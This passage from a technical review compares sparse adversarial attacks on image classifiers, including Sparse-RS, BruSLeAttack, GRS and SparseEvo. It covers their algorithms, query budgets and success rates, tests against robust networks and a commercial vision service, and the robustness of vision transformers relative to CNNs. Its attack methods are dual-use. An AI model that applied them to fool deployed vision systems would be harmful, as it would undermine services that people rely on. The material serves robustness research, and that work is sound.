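The loss is the margin in an untargeted attack and, in a targeted one, the cross-entropy, which falls as the probability of the target class rises. The number of pixels swapped at a time falls on a fixed schedule. With 50 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, the untargeted ImageNet attack swaps about eight pixels at first, four after 50 queries and one from query 4,000 on.

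Croce and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. On ImageNet, the results were:

| Task | Network | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class, 50 pixels | VGG-16 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| Any wrong class, 50 pixels | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| Any wrong class, 150 pixels | VGG-16 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
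| Any wrong class, 150 pixels | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| Chosen class, 150 pixels | VGG-16 | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| Chosen class, 150 pixels | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

A median of 25 queries is possible only if a great many sets of 150 pixels work. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of images take thousands of queries.

Other ways of using the same scores did worse. A version of PGD₀ that estimated the gradient from differences between scores succeeded on 38.0% of images for the task in the second row. CornerSearch, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein, first runs the exhaustive single-pixel search described above, then combines the promising pixels. Sparse-RS usually finishes long before that search ends.

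### How much greedy acceptance can help

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simple model to calculate how much greedy acceptance speeds up a blind search. An image has N pixels, of which γ are helpful, and the attacker changes k at a time. The model makes four assumptions:

- Each helpful pixel in the set lowers the margin by the same amount, whichever other pixels are there.
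- The remaining pixels have no effect.
- Every changed pixel already has its best colour.
- The attack succeeds once the set contains r helpful pixels.

The paper's example has N = 1,024, γ = 50, k = 20 and r = 10. Suppose the current set contains j helpful pixels, and the attacker swaps one random pixel in the set for one outside it. The margin falls only if the swap removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one, which has probability

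(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004.

With no helpful pixels in the set, this is about 5%, so the first improvement takes 20.1 steps on average. With nine, it is about 2.2%, and the tenth helpful pixel takes 44.5 steps. Greedy acceptance rejects every other swap, so the count never falls, and the waiting times simply add up:

20.1 + 21.6 + … + 44.5 ≈ 300 steps.

Now suppose the attacker accepts every swap and the swaps carry no information about which pixels are helpful. Each set is then no better than a random one, which contains about one helpful pixel on average. The chance that it contains ten is at most

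C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

or one success in about 7 × 10⁷ steps. This is an upper bound on the chance of success. The exact probability in this example is about one in 250 million.

Croce and colleagues had already derived the same kind of sum for a linear classifier with 0/1 inputs, in the case where all k pixels must be helpful. With the numbers above, getting 20 helpful pixels out of 20 would take about 2,070 steps, including 648 for the last one. An attacker who needs only ten helpful pixels finishes in a seventh of the time.

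Real networks don't fully match these assumptions. Sparse-RS picks colours at random, and if only one of the eight extreme colours worked for each helpful pixel, the 300 steps would become about 2,400. Real pixels also differ in how much they help. The swap tests described earlier give more support to the assumption that effects add up, although they covered single swaps, not whole sets.

Keeping a population doesn't help in this model. Suppose two separate searches each find five helpful pixels, with none in common, in about 117 steps each, or 235 in total. The attacker then recombines them by copying random pixels from the second set into the first, one at a time, and keeping improvements. A quarter of the second set is helpful, compared with 5% of the image, so these swaps succeed more often and the remaining five pixels take only about 76 steps. That brings the total to about 310, slightly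 more than the 300 for one candidate. The model also has no local minima, since some swap always improves a set that has not yet succeeded. Escaping local minima is the main reason for keeping a population, so the model leaves out the case where evolution should help most.

Greedy acceptance in this form requires scores. A label-only attacker who starts from the original image sees the same label with nine helpful pixels as with none, and so has only the one-in-250-million chance. Starting from a misclassified image avoids this problem. If all 1,024 pixels in that image differ from the original, the attacker can restore them one at a time, undoing a restoration only when the correct label returns. After at most 1,024 queries, exactly ten helpful pixels remain changed. This is also keeping what works, but the starting image must have the right colours for at least ten helpful pixels.

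### BruSLeAttack: learning which pixels matter

Sparse-RS chooses its swaps without using what earlier queries revealed about individual pixels. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024), a score-based attack from the team that developed SparseEvo, tries to use this information. It first fixes the colours by generating a random image in which every channel is 0 or 1, so the search only has to choose which k pixels to copy from that image. For a given set of 20 pixels, this reduces the number of possible colourings from 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, to one.

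The attack starts with the best of several random sets and gives every pixel a weight,

α + (a + 0.01)/(n + 0.01) − 1,

where α is the starting weight, n is the number of rounds in which the pixel was in the set, and a is the number of times that removing it failed to lower the loss. (The printed formula for a has the condition the wrong way round, counting added pixels, but the accompanying text describes removed ones.) With α = 1, a pixel with five failed removals in 20 rounds has a weight of 0.25, and one with none has a weight of 0.0005. When choosing which pixels to keep, the attack is about 500 times as likely to draw the first.

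A pixel that has never been in the set keeps its full starting weight, so the formula also favours untried pixels as replacements. The attack multiplies a replacement's weight by the difference between its original and new colours, because larger changes tend to move the image further towards the decision boundary. Like Sparse-RS, the attack accepts changes greedily.

Vo and colleagues compared the two attacks with 5,000 queries per image. The table gives the share of initially correct ImageNet images that two ResNet-50 networks still classified correctly:

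| Changed pixels | Standard network: Sparse-RS | Standard network: BruSLeAttack | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks: Sparse-RS | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks: BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.6% | 24.0% | 43.8% | 42.2% |
| 40 | 13.2% | 6.8% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 1.0% | 12.2% | 11.8% |

BruSLeAttack is clearly better than Sparse-RS on the standard network, but barely better on the adversarially trained one. In targeted 500-pixel attacks on the standard network, its success rate was about ten percentage points higher between 2,000 and 6,000 queries. It also fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, on every test image within 5,000 queries, while Sparse-RS failed on four. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, still treats BruSLeAttack as the state of the art.

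Direct comparisons between BruSLeAttack and evolutionary attacks provide little evidence about whether evolution helps. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack with 10,000 queries did much better than SparseEvo with 20,000, but BruSLeAttack could use the model's scores, while SparseEvo had only its predicted labels. *GreedyPixel* (2025) notes that BruSLeAttack has higher success rates than the one-pixel attack, but this is expected because BruSLeAttack may change many pixels.

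Access to the classifier's scores can make a large difference even without a population. Sparse-RS uses scores and Pointwise uses only labels, but both hold a single candidate and keep changes that work. On a handwritten-digit classifier designed to resist attacks, with a budget of 12 pixels, Sparse-RS raised the error rate to 55% and Pointwise raised it to 31%. However, the two attacks also start from different images, Pointwise from a misclassified one and Sparse-RS from the original.

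### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is another way to learn from earlier queries. Instead of keeping a weight for each pixel, it trains a small network, called the agent, to propose changes that earn a high reward. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) applies it to semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image. The attacker sees these classes but no scores.

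For each class in the model's first prediction, SegPAR gives its agent the part of the image that contains that class, and the agent chooses a few pixels and their colours. The reward is the increase in the number of pixels whose label differs from the original prediction. SegPAR stores the best perturbation so far and, once the agent stops improving, makes it permanent and starts another round. It therefore also keeps what works, but its agent can learn from the proposals that fail.

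An earlier attack, RFPAR, used scores. Song and colleagues adapted it to labels by rewarding the agent for every label that changed from one step to the next. Under that reward, if one step turns 100 pixels from "road" to "car" and a later step turns 40 of them back, the agent is rewarded for both steps. SegPAR's reward counts the second step as a loss of 40.

They compared four attacks with about 1,000 queries per image. The results below are for a network called DeepLabv3 on photographs of city streets. Overlap is the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.798 before the attack.

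| Attack | Overlap after attack | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.433 | 5.72% |
| SparseEvo | 0.228 | 5.43% |
| RFPAR | 0.176 | 4.51% |
| SegPAR | 0.101 | 3.33% |

SegPAR reached the lowest overlap with the fewest changed pixels in all ten combinations of network and dataset. RFPAR, which also uses reinforcement learning, beat SparseEvo on overlap in only six of the ten, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain SegPAR's advantage. SegPAR's new reward and its separate treatment of each class probably matter more.

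These results may not carry over to image classification. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so the number of changed labels can rise gradually, much like a score, whereas a classifier returns one label for the whole image. SparseEvo and Pointwise, which Song and colleagues adapted from classification, use this count only to check whether enough labels are still wrong, so they ignore most of the information in it.

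### Sparse-AutoAttack and the networks that mislead gradients

Sparse-AutoAttack, the standard test introduced earlier, includes the blind swaps of Sparse-RS alongside two versions of sPGD, even though the attacker has the whole model. It runs the three attacks in turn and passes only the unbroken images to the next. On a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with 50 pixels, the two sPGD versions on their own leave 3.7% and 21.9% of images unbroken and Sparse-RS leaves 5.3%, but only 2.6% survive all three.

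Sparse-RS matters most on two CIFAR-10 networks that Zhong and Liu trained to resist sPGD. For the first, called sAT, they used ordinary adversarial training. The second, sTRADES, uses a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against resistance to attack. The training attacks could change up to 120 pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested sAT with much smaller budgets and found these shares of images unbroken:

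| Changed pixels | Better version of sPGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.1% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% |

Going from five pixels to 30 hardly helps sPGD, but lets Sparse-RS break more than half of all test images in addition. The extra pixels are useful, and sPGD fails to find them because the gradient ranks pixels badly on these networks. On sTRADES with 20 pixels, sPGD leaves at least 80.5% unbroken and Sparse-RS 61.4%. Sparse-RS does this with a third of the computation, as it needs no backward passes. (In seconds it can be slower, because the official code is less efficient.)

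Evaluated with sPGD alone, sAT would have appeared about 75% robust at 20 pixels, more than twice the 35.2% measured with the ensemble. Adding a search that does not use gradients is a standard safeguard against this kind of overestimate.

### Letting the gradient propose and the loss decide

The same paper combines the two approaches in one attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, or GRS. It holds one candidate, as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to choose the swaps:

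1. Predict from the gradient how much each pixel outside the set would lower the margin, and how much each pixel inside it contributes.
2. Draw pixels to add, favouring large predicted gains, and pixels to remove, favouring small contributions.
3. Set each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of the gradient favours.
4. Run the network and keep the swap only if the true loss falls. Until a swap succeeds, do not propose the same pixels again.

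The draws are random because the rankings are unreliable. GRS rescales the predictions to have mean 0 and variance 1, which gives each pixel a score z, and draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T). The temperature T sets how closely the search follows the ranking. With T = 1, a pixel with z = 4 is 55 times as likely to be drawn as one with z = 0, but with T = 4 it is only 2.7 times as likely. GRS uses T = 4 for additions and T = 1 for removals, since the gradient is often better at ranking removals.

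The paper also proves a limit on how much a misleading gradient can slow the search. Let μ be the average score of the moves that would improve the candidate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the search proposes an improving move at least

exp(μ/T − 1/(2T²))

times as often as a blind search does. Suppose the gradient is misleading, with μ = −1. At T = 4, the factor is 0.75, so the search loses at most a quarter of its improving proposals. At T = 1, it could lose 78% of them. If the gradient is informative, with μ = 1, the factors are 1.24 and 1.65. A higher temperature thus gives up some of the possible gain for protection against a bad ranking. Real scores have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so these numbers are only illustrative.

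GRS was stronger than the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble, or within one percentage point of it, in 17 of 18 main tests, and significantly stronger in eight. It uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, compared with up to 70,000 for the ensemble. On sTRADES, GRS left 58.0% of images unbroken, against 61.3% for the ensemble. GRS needs gradients, so it cannot replace Sparse-RS or BruSLeAttack when the attacker can see only the model's scores.

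### Removing the acceptance test

The most direct evidence for greedy acceptance comes from running GRS without it. The table gives the share of images left unbroken:

| Network and budget | GRS | GRS accepting every swap |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard, 5 pixels | 6.0% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 pixels | 4.6% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES, 20 pixels | 58.0% | 87.2% |
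| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50, 50 pixels | 3.3% | 27.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 50 pixels | 4.0% | 13.1% |

For this kind of search, checking each change matters more than knowing the gradient. Across ten tests, accepting every swap left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images unbroken. Other changes had much smaller effects. In an earlier version of GRS that performed equally well on CIFAR-10, replacing the gradient's choice of colours with random ones left 0.9 to 2.5 points more images unbroken, and using no gradient at all left 1.3 to 5.9 points more.

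An attack can work without checking whether each step helps, as long as its steps aren't random. sPGD accepts every step, yet it fails on only 3.7% of images on the standard ResNet-50. Its steps consistently follow the gradient, whereas random swaps soon undo earlier progress unless the harmful ones are rejected.

A search must also be able to revise its choices. GreedyPixel sets pixels one at a time, in an order fixed by the gradient at the original image. On the same ResNet-50 with 50 pixels, it left 42.2% of images unbroken. However, the researchers had to shorten its list of pixels to fit the budget, and it might do better in the setting it was designed for.

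### Did SparseEvo match white-box attacks?

Vo and colleagues reported that SparseEvo, which sees only labels, achieves success rates comparable to those of PGD₀, which they described as the state-of-the-art white-box attack. How impressive this is depends on how strong PGD₀ is, and three papers give very different figures for it in untargeted attacks on a standard ResNet-50:

| Source | Changed pixels | PGD₀ settings | Images left unbroken |
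|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | 100 | best result over several budgets | 5% of initially correct images |
| Vo and colleagues | 200 | best result over several budgets | 0% of initially correct images |
| Croce and colleagues | 50 | 2,000 steps of size 7,526 | 18.8% of all images |
| *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | 50 | 100 restarts of 100 steps, size 471 | 48.2% of all images |

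Part of the difference arises because Vo and colleagues allowed two to four times as many pixels and left out images that the network had misclassified from the start. The network classifies about 76% of images correctly, so the last two figures correspond to roughly 25% and 63% of those images.

The gap between 18.8% and 48.2% needs another explanation, since both figures are for 50 pixels and count all images. The test images were probably about equally difficult, because Sparse-RS left 4.2% unbroken in one paper and 5.3% in the other. The likely cause is the step size, which was 16 times smaller in the test that gave 48.2%. A new pixel can enter PGD₀'s set only if a single step changes it more than a pixel already there has been changed. Small steps rarely do this, so the set stays much the same. The 48.2% figure therefore probably understates what PGD₀ can do. Vo and colleagues found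 a median of about 25 pixels per successful attack, which fits the better-tuned run that gave 18.8%.

Even the better-tuned PGD₀ is a weak standard. Its figure is 18.8%, against 4.2% for Sparse-RS on the same images and 2.6% for sparse-AutoAttack in the later test. Zhong and Liu also note that networks trained against PGD₀ remain easy to break with stronger sparse attacks.

SparseEvo matches PGD₀ only when the budget is generous. With 200 pixels and 5,000 queries, both attacks break every image. With 100 pixels, the difference is clear, and score-based attacks do better still:

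| Attack | Access | Queries | Initially correct images left unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseEvo | labels | 5,000 | 17% |
| PGD₀ | whole model | no limit | 5% |
| Sparse-RS | scores | 5,000 | 4.6% |
| BruSLeAttack | scores | 5,000 | 1.0% |

The first two rows come from 100 images and the last two from a different set of 500, so small differences mean little. The BruSLeAttack paper doesn't state whether the test in the last two rows was targeted, but the success rates are too high for a targeted attack with so few queries.

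The same pattern appears in targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries, SparseEvo needed a median of 381 pixels on ResNet-50, while PGD₀ needed about 306. With the same number of queries, Sparse-RS reached the target class on about 80% of images by changing only 150 pixels. SparseEvo does well for an attack that sees only labels, but it is competitive with the white-box attack PGD₀, not with white-box attacks in general.

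### Does a population help?

The tests so far compare attacks that differ in several ways at once. A few other tests, all of score-based attacks, come closer to isolating the effect of the population.

When Roith and colleagues reran the one-pixel attack, differential evolution succeeded more often on all three networks than randomly changing a single candidate. A one-pixel attack has no partly correct set of pixels to build on, so the search has to look in many places, and a population of 400 starting candidates does that better than one candidate.

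The advantage shrinks with more pixels. In Williams and Li's untargeted CIFAR-10 test, their two-candidate attack had only a slightly higher success rate than Sparse-RS with the same ranking rule. Removing crossover did not change that rate, so recombination cannot explain the difference.

Restarting a search may provide much of the benefit of a population. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared two independent GRS runs of 10,000 steps with one run of 23,000. The two shorter runs broke more images in nine of 13 CIFAR-10 tests while using slightly less computation, though the largest gain was only 1.4 percentage points. Some searches evidently get stuck, and restarting them helps more than running them longer. Because the runs never exchanged pixels, this result supports having more than one candidate but doesn't show that recombining candidates helps.

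No published test of label-only attacks seems to compare a population with a single candidate under equal queries and otherwise identical rules. The closest is the comparison of SparseEvo with the improved versions of Pointwise, but these attacks also differ in how they restore pixels. Vo and colleagues varied SparseEvo's population size but did not go below ten. With a population of one, the attack would clear a small fraction of the changed pixels at random and keep the result whenever the label stayed wrong. Under SparseEvo's published rules, the full attack does exactly this after its first nine accepted masks, so the two versions should perform almost equally well.

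## Are vision transformers harder to fool with a few pixels than convolutional networks?

On ImageNet, the two transformers that researchers have tested most thoroughly are harder to fool with a few scattered pixels than comparable convolutional networks. For one of them, ViT-B/16, an attack must change roughly twice as many pixels as for a ResNet-50 to reach the same success rate. On CIFAR-10 the difference is small, and it can disappear or reverse with a different attack or training method. The networks also differ in how they were trained, which may explain much of the ImageNet result.

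### SparseEvo on ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50

When Vo and colleagues introduced SparseEvo, they also used it to compare a ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into 16×16 patches. The two networks have similar clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images they classify correctly: 76.15% for the ResNet and 77.91% for the ViT. Vo and colleagues attacked 100 initially correct ImageNet images with SparseEvo and the white-box attack PGD₀. The table gives the share still classified correctly after the attack:

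| Task and pixel limit | Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class, 100 pixels | SparseEvo, 2,000 queries | 20% | 45% |
| | SparseEvo, 5,000 queries | 17% | 35% |
| | PGD₀ | 5% | 31% |
| Any wrong class, 200 pixels | SparseEvo, 2,000 queries | 5% | 25% |
| | SparseEvo, 5,000 queries | 0% | 7% |
| | PGD₀ | 0% | 14% |
| Chosen class, 1,003 pixels | SparseEvo, 10,000 queries | 66.8% | 20% |
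| | SparseEvo, 20,000 queries | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| | PGD₀ | 2.0% | 4.4% |

In the untargeted attacks, the ViT is harder to fool than the ResNet in every row. The size of the gap is uncertain because there are so few images that each one counts for a percentage point. For 200 pixels and 2,000 queries, the 95% ranges are about 17–34% for the ViT and 2–11% for the ResNet. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

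At 5,000 queries the evidence is weaker. Seven images survived on the ViT and none on the ResNet. If the networks were equally robust, all seven survivors would come from the same network about 1.6% of the time, as often as seven coin tosses all land alike. The ViT is probably more robust here, but the true gap could be anywhere from about two to 14 percentage points.

The gap also shrank from 20 points to seven as the attack went on. Vo and colleagues report that SparseEvo needs about 3,000 queries to converge on the ViT, so many of its searches were unfinished at 2,000. The starting image may add to the delay, because SparseEvo has to start with more changed pixels when a network tolerates more noise. The 2,000-query result therefore shows that the ViT takes longer to attack, and the 5,000-query result is the better guide to how many pixels must be changed to fool it.

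The targeted attacks seem to contradict this. After 10,000 queries, 66.8% of attacks on the ResNet had failed, compared with only 20% on the ViT. The percentages are all multiples of 0.2%, which fits 500 attacks (five target classes for each of 100 images). Attacks on the same image are not independent, but even if the sample were effectively 100, a 47-point gap would be far too large to be due to chance.

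The reversal probably reflects how the attack works more than the size of the smallest perturbation. A targeted SparseEvo attack starts with a complete photograph of the target class and restores 0.1% of the changed pixels at a time. Getting from 50,176 changed pixels to 1,003 takes about 3,900 successful steps, so an attack can finish within 10,000 queries only if at least 39% of its attempts succeed. On the ViT, 80% of attacks finished within that limit, compared with 33% on the ResNet. The ViT evidently still classifies the image as the target class as random pixels of the target photograph are removed. This tolerance of random damage, which would normally count as robustness, helps the attacker here.

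The difference is gone by 20,000 queries. Assuming there were 500 attacks, 11 failed on the ResNet and 12 on the ViT. But with 1,003 pixels nearly every attack succeeds on either network, so this doesn't show that the two are equally robust to small perturbations. A useful comparison needs smaller pixel budgets, at which more attacks fail.

### Smaller budgets and more images

Vo and colleagues provided such a comparison two years later with BruSLeAttack, which uses the model's scores. They attacked the same two architectures and a second ResNet-50, trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset with altered textures. The untargeted tests used 500 images and 5,000 queries, and the targeted ones used 200 images, five target classes for each and 10,000 queries. These are the shares of attacks that failed:

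| Task | Changed pixels | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, stylised images | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 20 | 27.6% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| | 40 | 9.2% | 11.4% | 25.4% |
| | 80 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 10.0% |
| | 100 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| Chosen class | 200 | 17.3% | 29.1% | 51.0% |
| | 300 | 7.0% | 13.0% | 32.7% |
| | 400 | 3.6% | 7.6% | 21.0% |
| | 500 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 13.2% |

(For the standard ResNet-50 with 20 pixels, the paper gives 24.0% in one place and 27.6% in another. The discrepancy is small next to the gap between the networks.)

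The ViT is harder to fool in every row. Changing 40 pixels fools it about as often as changing 20 fools the standard ResNet, and changing 80 about as often as changing 40. In the targeted attacks, 400 pixels succeed slightly less often on the ViT than 200 do on the ResNet. The ViT therefore takes about twice as many pixels, or slightly more, for the same success rate.

Fooling a vision transformer also takes more queries. In targeted attacks with 500 pixels, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 88.6% of attempts against the standard ResNet after 4,000 queries, but on only 86.8% against the ViT after 10,000.

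Extra queries narrow the gap much more at some pixel budgets than at others. When the attack could change 100 pixels and any wrong class counted as success, the ViT's advantage fell from 19 points after 1,000 queries to six after 5,000, so most of the early advantage was due to the attack needing more queries to fool the ViT. With 20 pixels, the advantage fell only from 28 points to 26. That is better evidence that fooling the ViT takes larger perturbations, although an attack with a much higher query limit might still reduce the advantage.

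These results also fit the tie under SparseEvo. With 500 pixels, 13.2% of targeted attacks on the ViT still failed, and this share was falling by more than five points per 2,000 queries. At twice that budget, very few attacks would probably fail on either network.

Vo and colleagues suggest that the ViT is harder to fool because of its receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given value inside the network. Some attention heads in its early layers draw on the entire image, so a few altered pixels are only a small part of their input. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the same property could also help the attacker by spreading the effect of a changed pixel to every token at once. A test would need networks that differ in their receptive field and in little else.

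### Networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the paper that introduced GRS, includes a different transformer, XCiT-S12. The networks it uses for comparison come from RobustBench, a public benchmark that distributes robust models. On ImageNet these are a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues and a ResNet-50 by Wong and colleagues. All four networks were products of adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports these shares of 1,000 images left unbroken by the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble:

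| Changed pixels | ResNet-18 (Salman) | ResNet-50 (Salman) | ResNet-50 (Wong) | XCiT-S12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.4% | 19.1% | 16.9% | 46.1% |
| 50 | 4.2% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 14.7% |

Attacking the XCiT with 100 pixels works about as well as attacking the ResNets with 20. This difference is larger than the one between ViT-B/16 and the standard ResNet-50, but the percentages here are robust accuracies, so a network with higher clean accuracy starts from a higher number.

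On CIFAR-10 the XCiT's lead is much smaller. With 20 pixels, the ensemble failed to fool an XCiT-S12 on 8.9% of images, compared with 5.2% to 7.6% for four convolutional networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The XCiT was tested on 1,000 images and the strongest of the four, a ResNet-18 by Sehwag and colleagues, on 2,000, so the 1.3-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. The 3.7-point gap between the XCiT and the weakest of the four, a wide ResNet by Wang and colleagues, is probably real.

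### Correcting for clean accuracy

The fair comparison is the share of a network's correct classifications that remain correct under attack, which is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The result tables for GRS do not include clean accuracy, but they give a minimum for it. An attack cannot increase the number of images a network classifies correctly, so clean accuracy is at least as high as the highest robust accuracy under any of the attacks on the same images.

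For example, PGD₀ left 36.6% of images unbroken on Salman's ResNet-50, so that network must have classified at least 36.6% correctly to begin with. The 7.6% that survived the ensemble are then at most 7.6/36.6, or 21%, of the initially correct images. For the lower limit, suppose the network had been right about every image. The same calculation for all four networks at 50 pixels gives:

| Network | Unbroken, of all images | Minimum clean accuracy | Unbroken, of initially correct images |
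|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Salman) | 4.2% | 26.7% | 4–16% |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | 7.6% | 36.6% | 8–21% |
| ResNet-50 (Wong) | 7.6% | 31.5% | 8–24% |
| XCiT-S12 | 28.4% | 58.6% | 28–48% |

The ResNets' ranges end below the start of the XCiT's range, so clean accuracy alone cannot explain the XCiT's lead at 50 pixels.

The true figures for the ResNets are probably well below their upper limits. BruSLeAttack tested a different network from Salman's, an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 62.42%. If Salman's network has a similar clean accuracy, about 12% of the images it initially classified correctly survived.

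At 20 pixels the limits overlap, so we can't tell from them alone which network is harder to fool. But Salman's ResNet-50 could match the XCiT there only if its clean accuracy were 41% or lower, which would be surprisingly poor for such a network.

The same limits are too wide to be useful on CIFAR-10, but robust networks have a narrower range of clean accuracies there. *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces part of the RobustBench leaderboard, in which six neighbouring entries have clean accuracies between 85.32% and 91.73%. If the five networks compared here fall in that range, between 9.7% and 10.4% of the images the XCiT initially classified correctly survived the attack, compared with between 5.7% and 8.9% for the convolutional networks. The order of the networks stays the same, and the narrowest gap is still in doubt.

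### The verdict depends on the attack

An architecture can look robust simply because an attack works poorly on it. The tests of GRS make this easy to check, because they include seven individual attacks on the same images. The next table gives the share of all images left unbroken, with ranges across the three ImageNet ResNets and the four CIFAR-10 convolutional networks:

| Attack | ImageNet, 50 pixels: ResNets | ImageNet, 50 pixels: XCiT | CIFAR-10, 20 pixels: CNNs | CIFAR-10, 20 pixels: XCiT |
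|---|---|---|---|---|
| sPGD, better version | 5.3–10.6% | 30.5% | 8.7–10.0% | 9.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.5–9.5% | 40.3% | 5.8–9.2% | 16.3% |
| σ-zero | 5.5–8.1% | 37.2% | 18.8–23.4% | 28.3% |
| PGD₀ | 26.7–36.6% | 55.1% | 21.4–27.6% | 23.4% |
| GreedyPixel | 19.0–34.1% | 58.6% | 48.2–50.5% | 60.9% |
| GRS | 4.0–7.7% | 26.4% | 3.1–5.0% | 8.5% |
| Ensemble and GRS combined | 3.2–6.1% | 23.4% | 2.6–4.2% | 7.4% |

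On ImageNet, the XCiT is the most robust model under every attack, but the size of its lead varies. Its lead over Salman's ResNet-50 is 31 points under Sparse-RS, 20 under sPGD and 17 when all the stronger attacks are combined. On CIFAR-10, even the ranking depends on the attack. The XCiT is no more robust than the convolutional networks under sPGD or PGD₀ alone, but under Sparse-RS alone it still classifies about twice as many images correctly as most of them do.

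Sparse-RS is particularly poor at measuring the XCiT's robustness. On ImageNet, the gap between Sparse-RS and sPGD is 3.2 points at 20 pixels, 9.8 at 50 and 18.2 at 100. On the three ResNets, the gap at 100 pixels is at most 2.8 points.

One reason is that the gradient is more informative on the XCiT. During the first 100 steps of a search, swaps proposed using the gradient were 4.3 times as likely to lower the loss as the blind swaps of Sparse-RS, compared with 1.2 to 2.2 times on the robust ResNets. Ignoring the gradient therefore weakens an attack more on this transformer than on the ResNets.

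This casts some doubt on the results for ViT-B/16. SparseEvo and BruSLeAttack both work without gradients, and the only white-box attack that Vo and colleagues ran on the ViT was PGD₀. With 200 pixels, PGD₀ failed on twice as many images as SparseEvo did, so it clearly missed perturbations that exist. If the gradient is as useful on ViT-B/16 as on the XCiT, a stronger white-box attack could reduce the ViT's advantage.

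Researchers have also used convolutional networks to develop most attacks. The final settings of GRS, for example, were chosen on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet ResNets, none of them transformers. With these settings, GRS still beat the ensemble on the ImageNet XCiT, but settings chosen for a transformer might do better.

In dense attacks, the architecture an attack was designed for can affect how robust each type of network appears. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) tested label-only attacks that minimise the ℓ2 norm and found convolutional networks less robust than ViTs under methods designed for convolutional networks. Tailoring the attack to ViTs made it stronger on ViTs and weaker on convolutional networks. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for attacks that change only a few scattered pixels.

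### What else differs between the networks

Even a perfect attack would compare two trained networks, and these differ in several ways besides their architecture.

The type of adversarial training can matter far more than the choice between convolution and attention. In the BruSLeAttack tests, the standard ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 7.4% of its initially correct images under a 100-pixel attack, compared with 66.4% for a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks. That ResNet has a clean accuracy of only 57.9%, but under attack it still classified about 38% of all images correctly, compared with about 6% for the ViT.

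On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained one wide ResNet against ℓ∞ attacks and another against ℓ2 attacks. The attack ensemble left 5.2% of images unbroken on the first and 9.0% on the second, a difference as large as the XCiT's biggest lead over the ℓ∞-trained convolutional networks. An ℓ2-trained wide ResNet by Rebuffi and colleagues kept 13.7% unbroken, well above the XCiT's 8.9%. sTRADES, a small ResNet trained directly on sparse attacks, kept 61.3%.

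Networks trained against the same kind of attack can still differ in their data augmentation, the random crops, colour shifts and other alterations applied to training images. On ImageNet, a lighter training recipe raised XCiT-S12's robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks by 13.1 percentage points over the usual recipe for vision transformers. This gain was measured under dense attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the lead under sparse attacks comes from the recipe, but it does show that a single architecture's apparent robustness can change by an amount comparable to that lead.

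The ResNet-50s by Salman and by Wong differ much less, by at most 2.2 points at any of the three budgets. So not every change of training recipe matters this much, and neither ResNet shows how a convolutional network would have done with the XCiT's recipe.

**Training data.** The standard ResNet-50 and the one trained on stylised images have the same architecture, but the first resisted 17.3% of targeted 200-pixel attacks and the second 29.1%. Different training images produced this gap of about 12 points, roughly a third of the ViT's lead over the standard ResNet. Vo and colleagues say that Google trained their ViT on ImageNet, but not whether this was the usual set of 1,000 classes or the much larger full collection. On CIFAR-10, the XCiT was trained on ImageNet first and then adapted to the smaller images, while Gowal and Wang trained their convolutional networks partly on artificially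 generated images.

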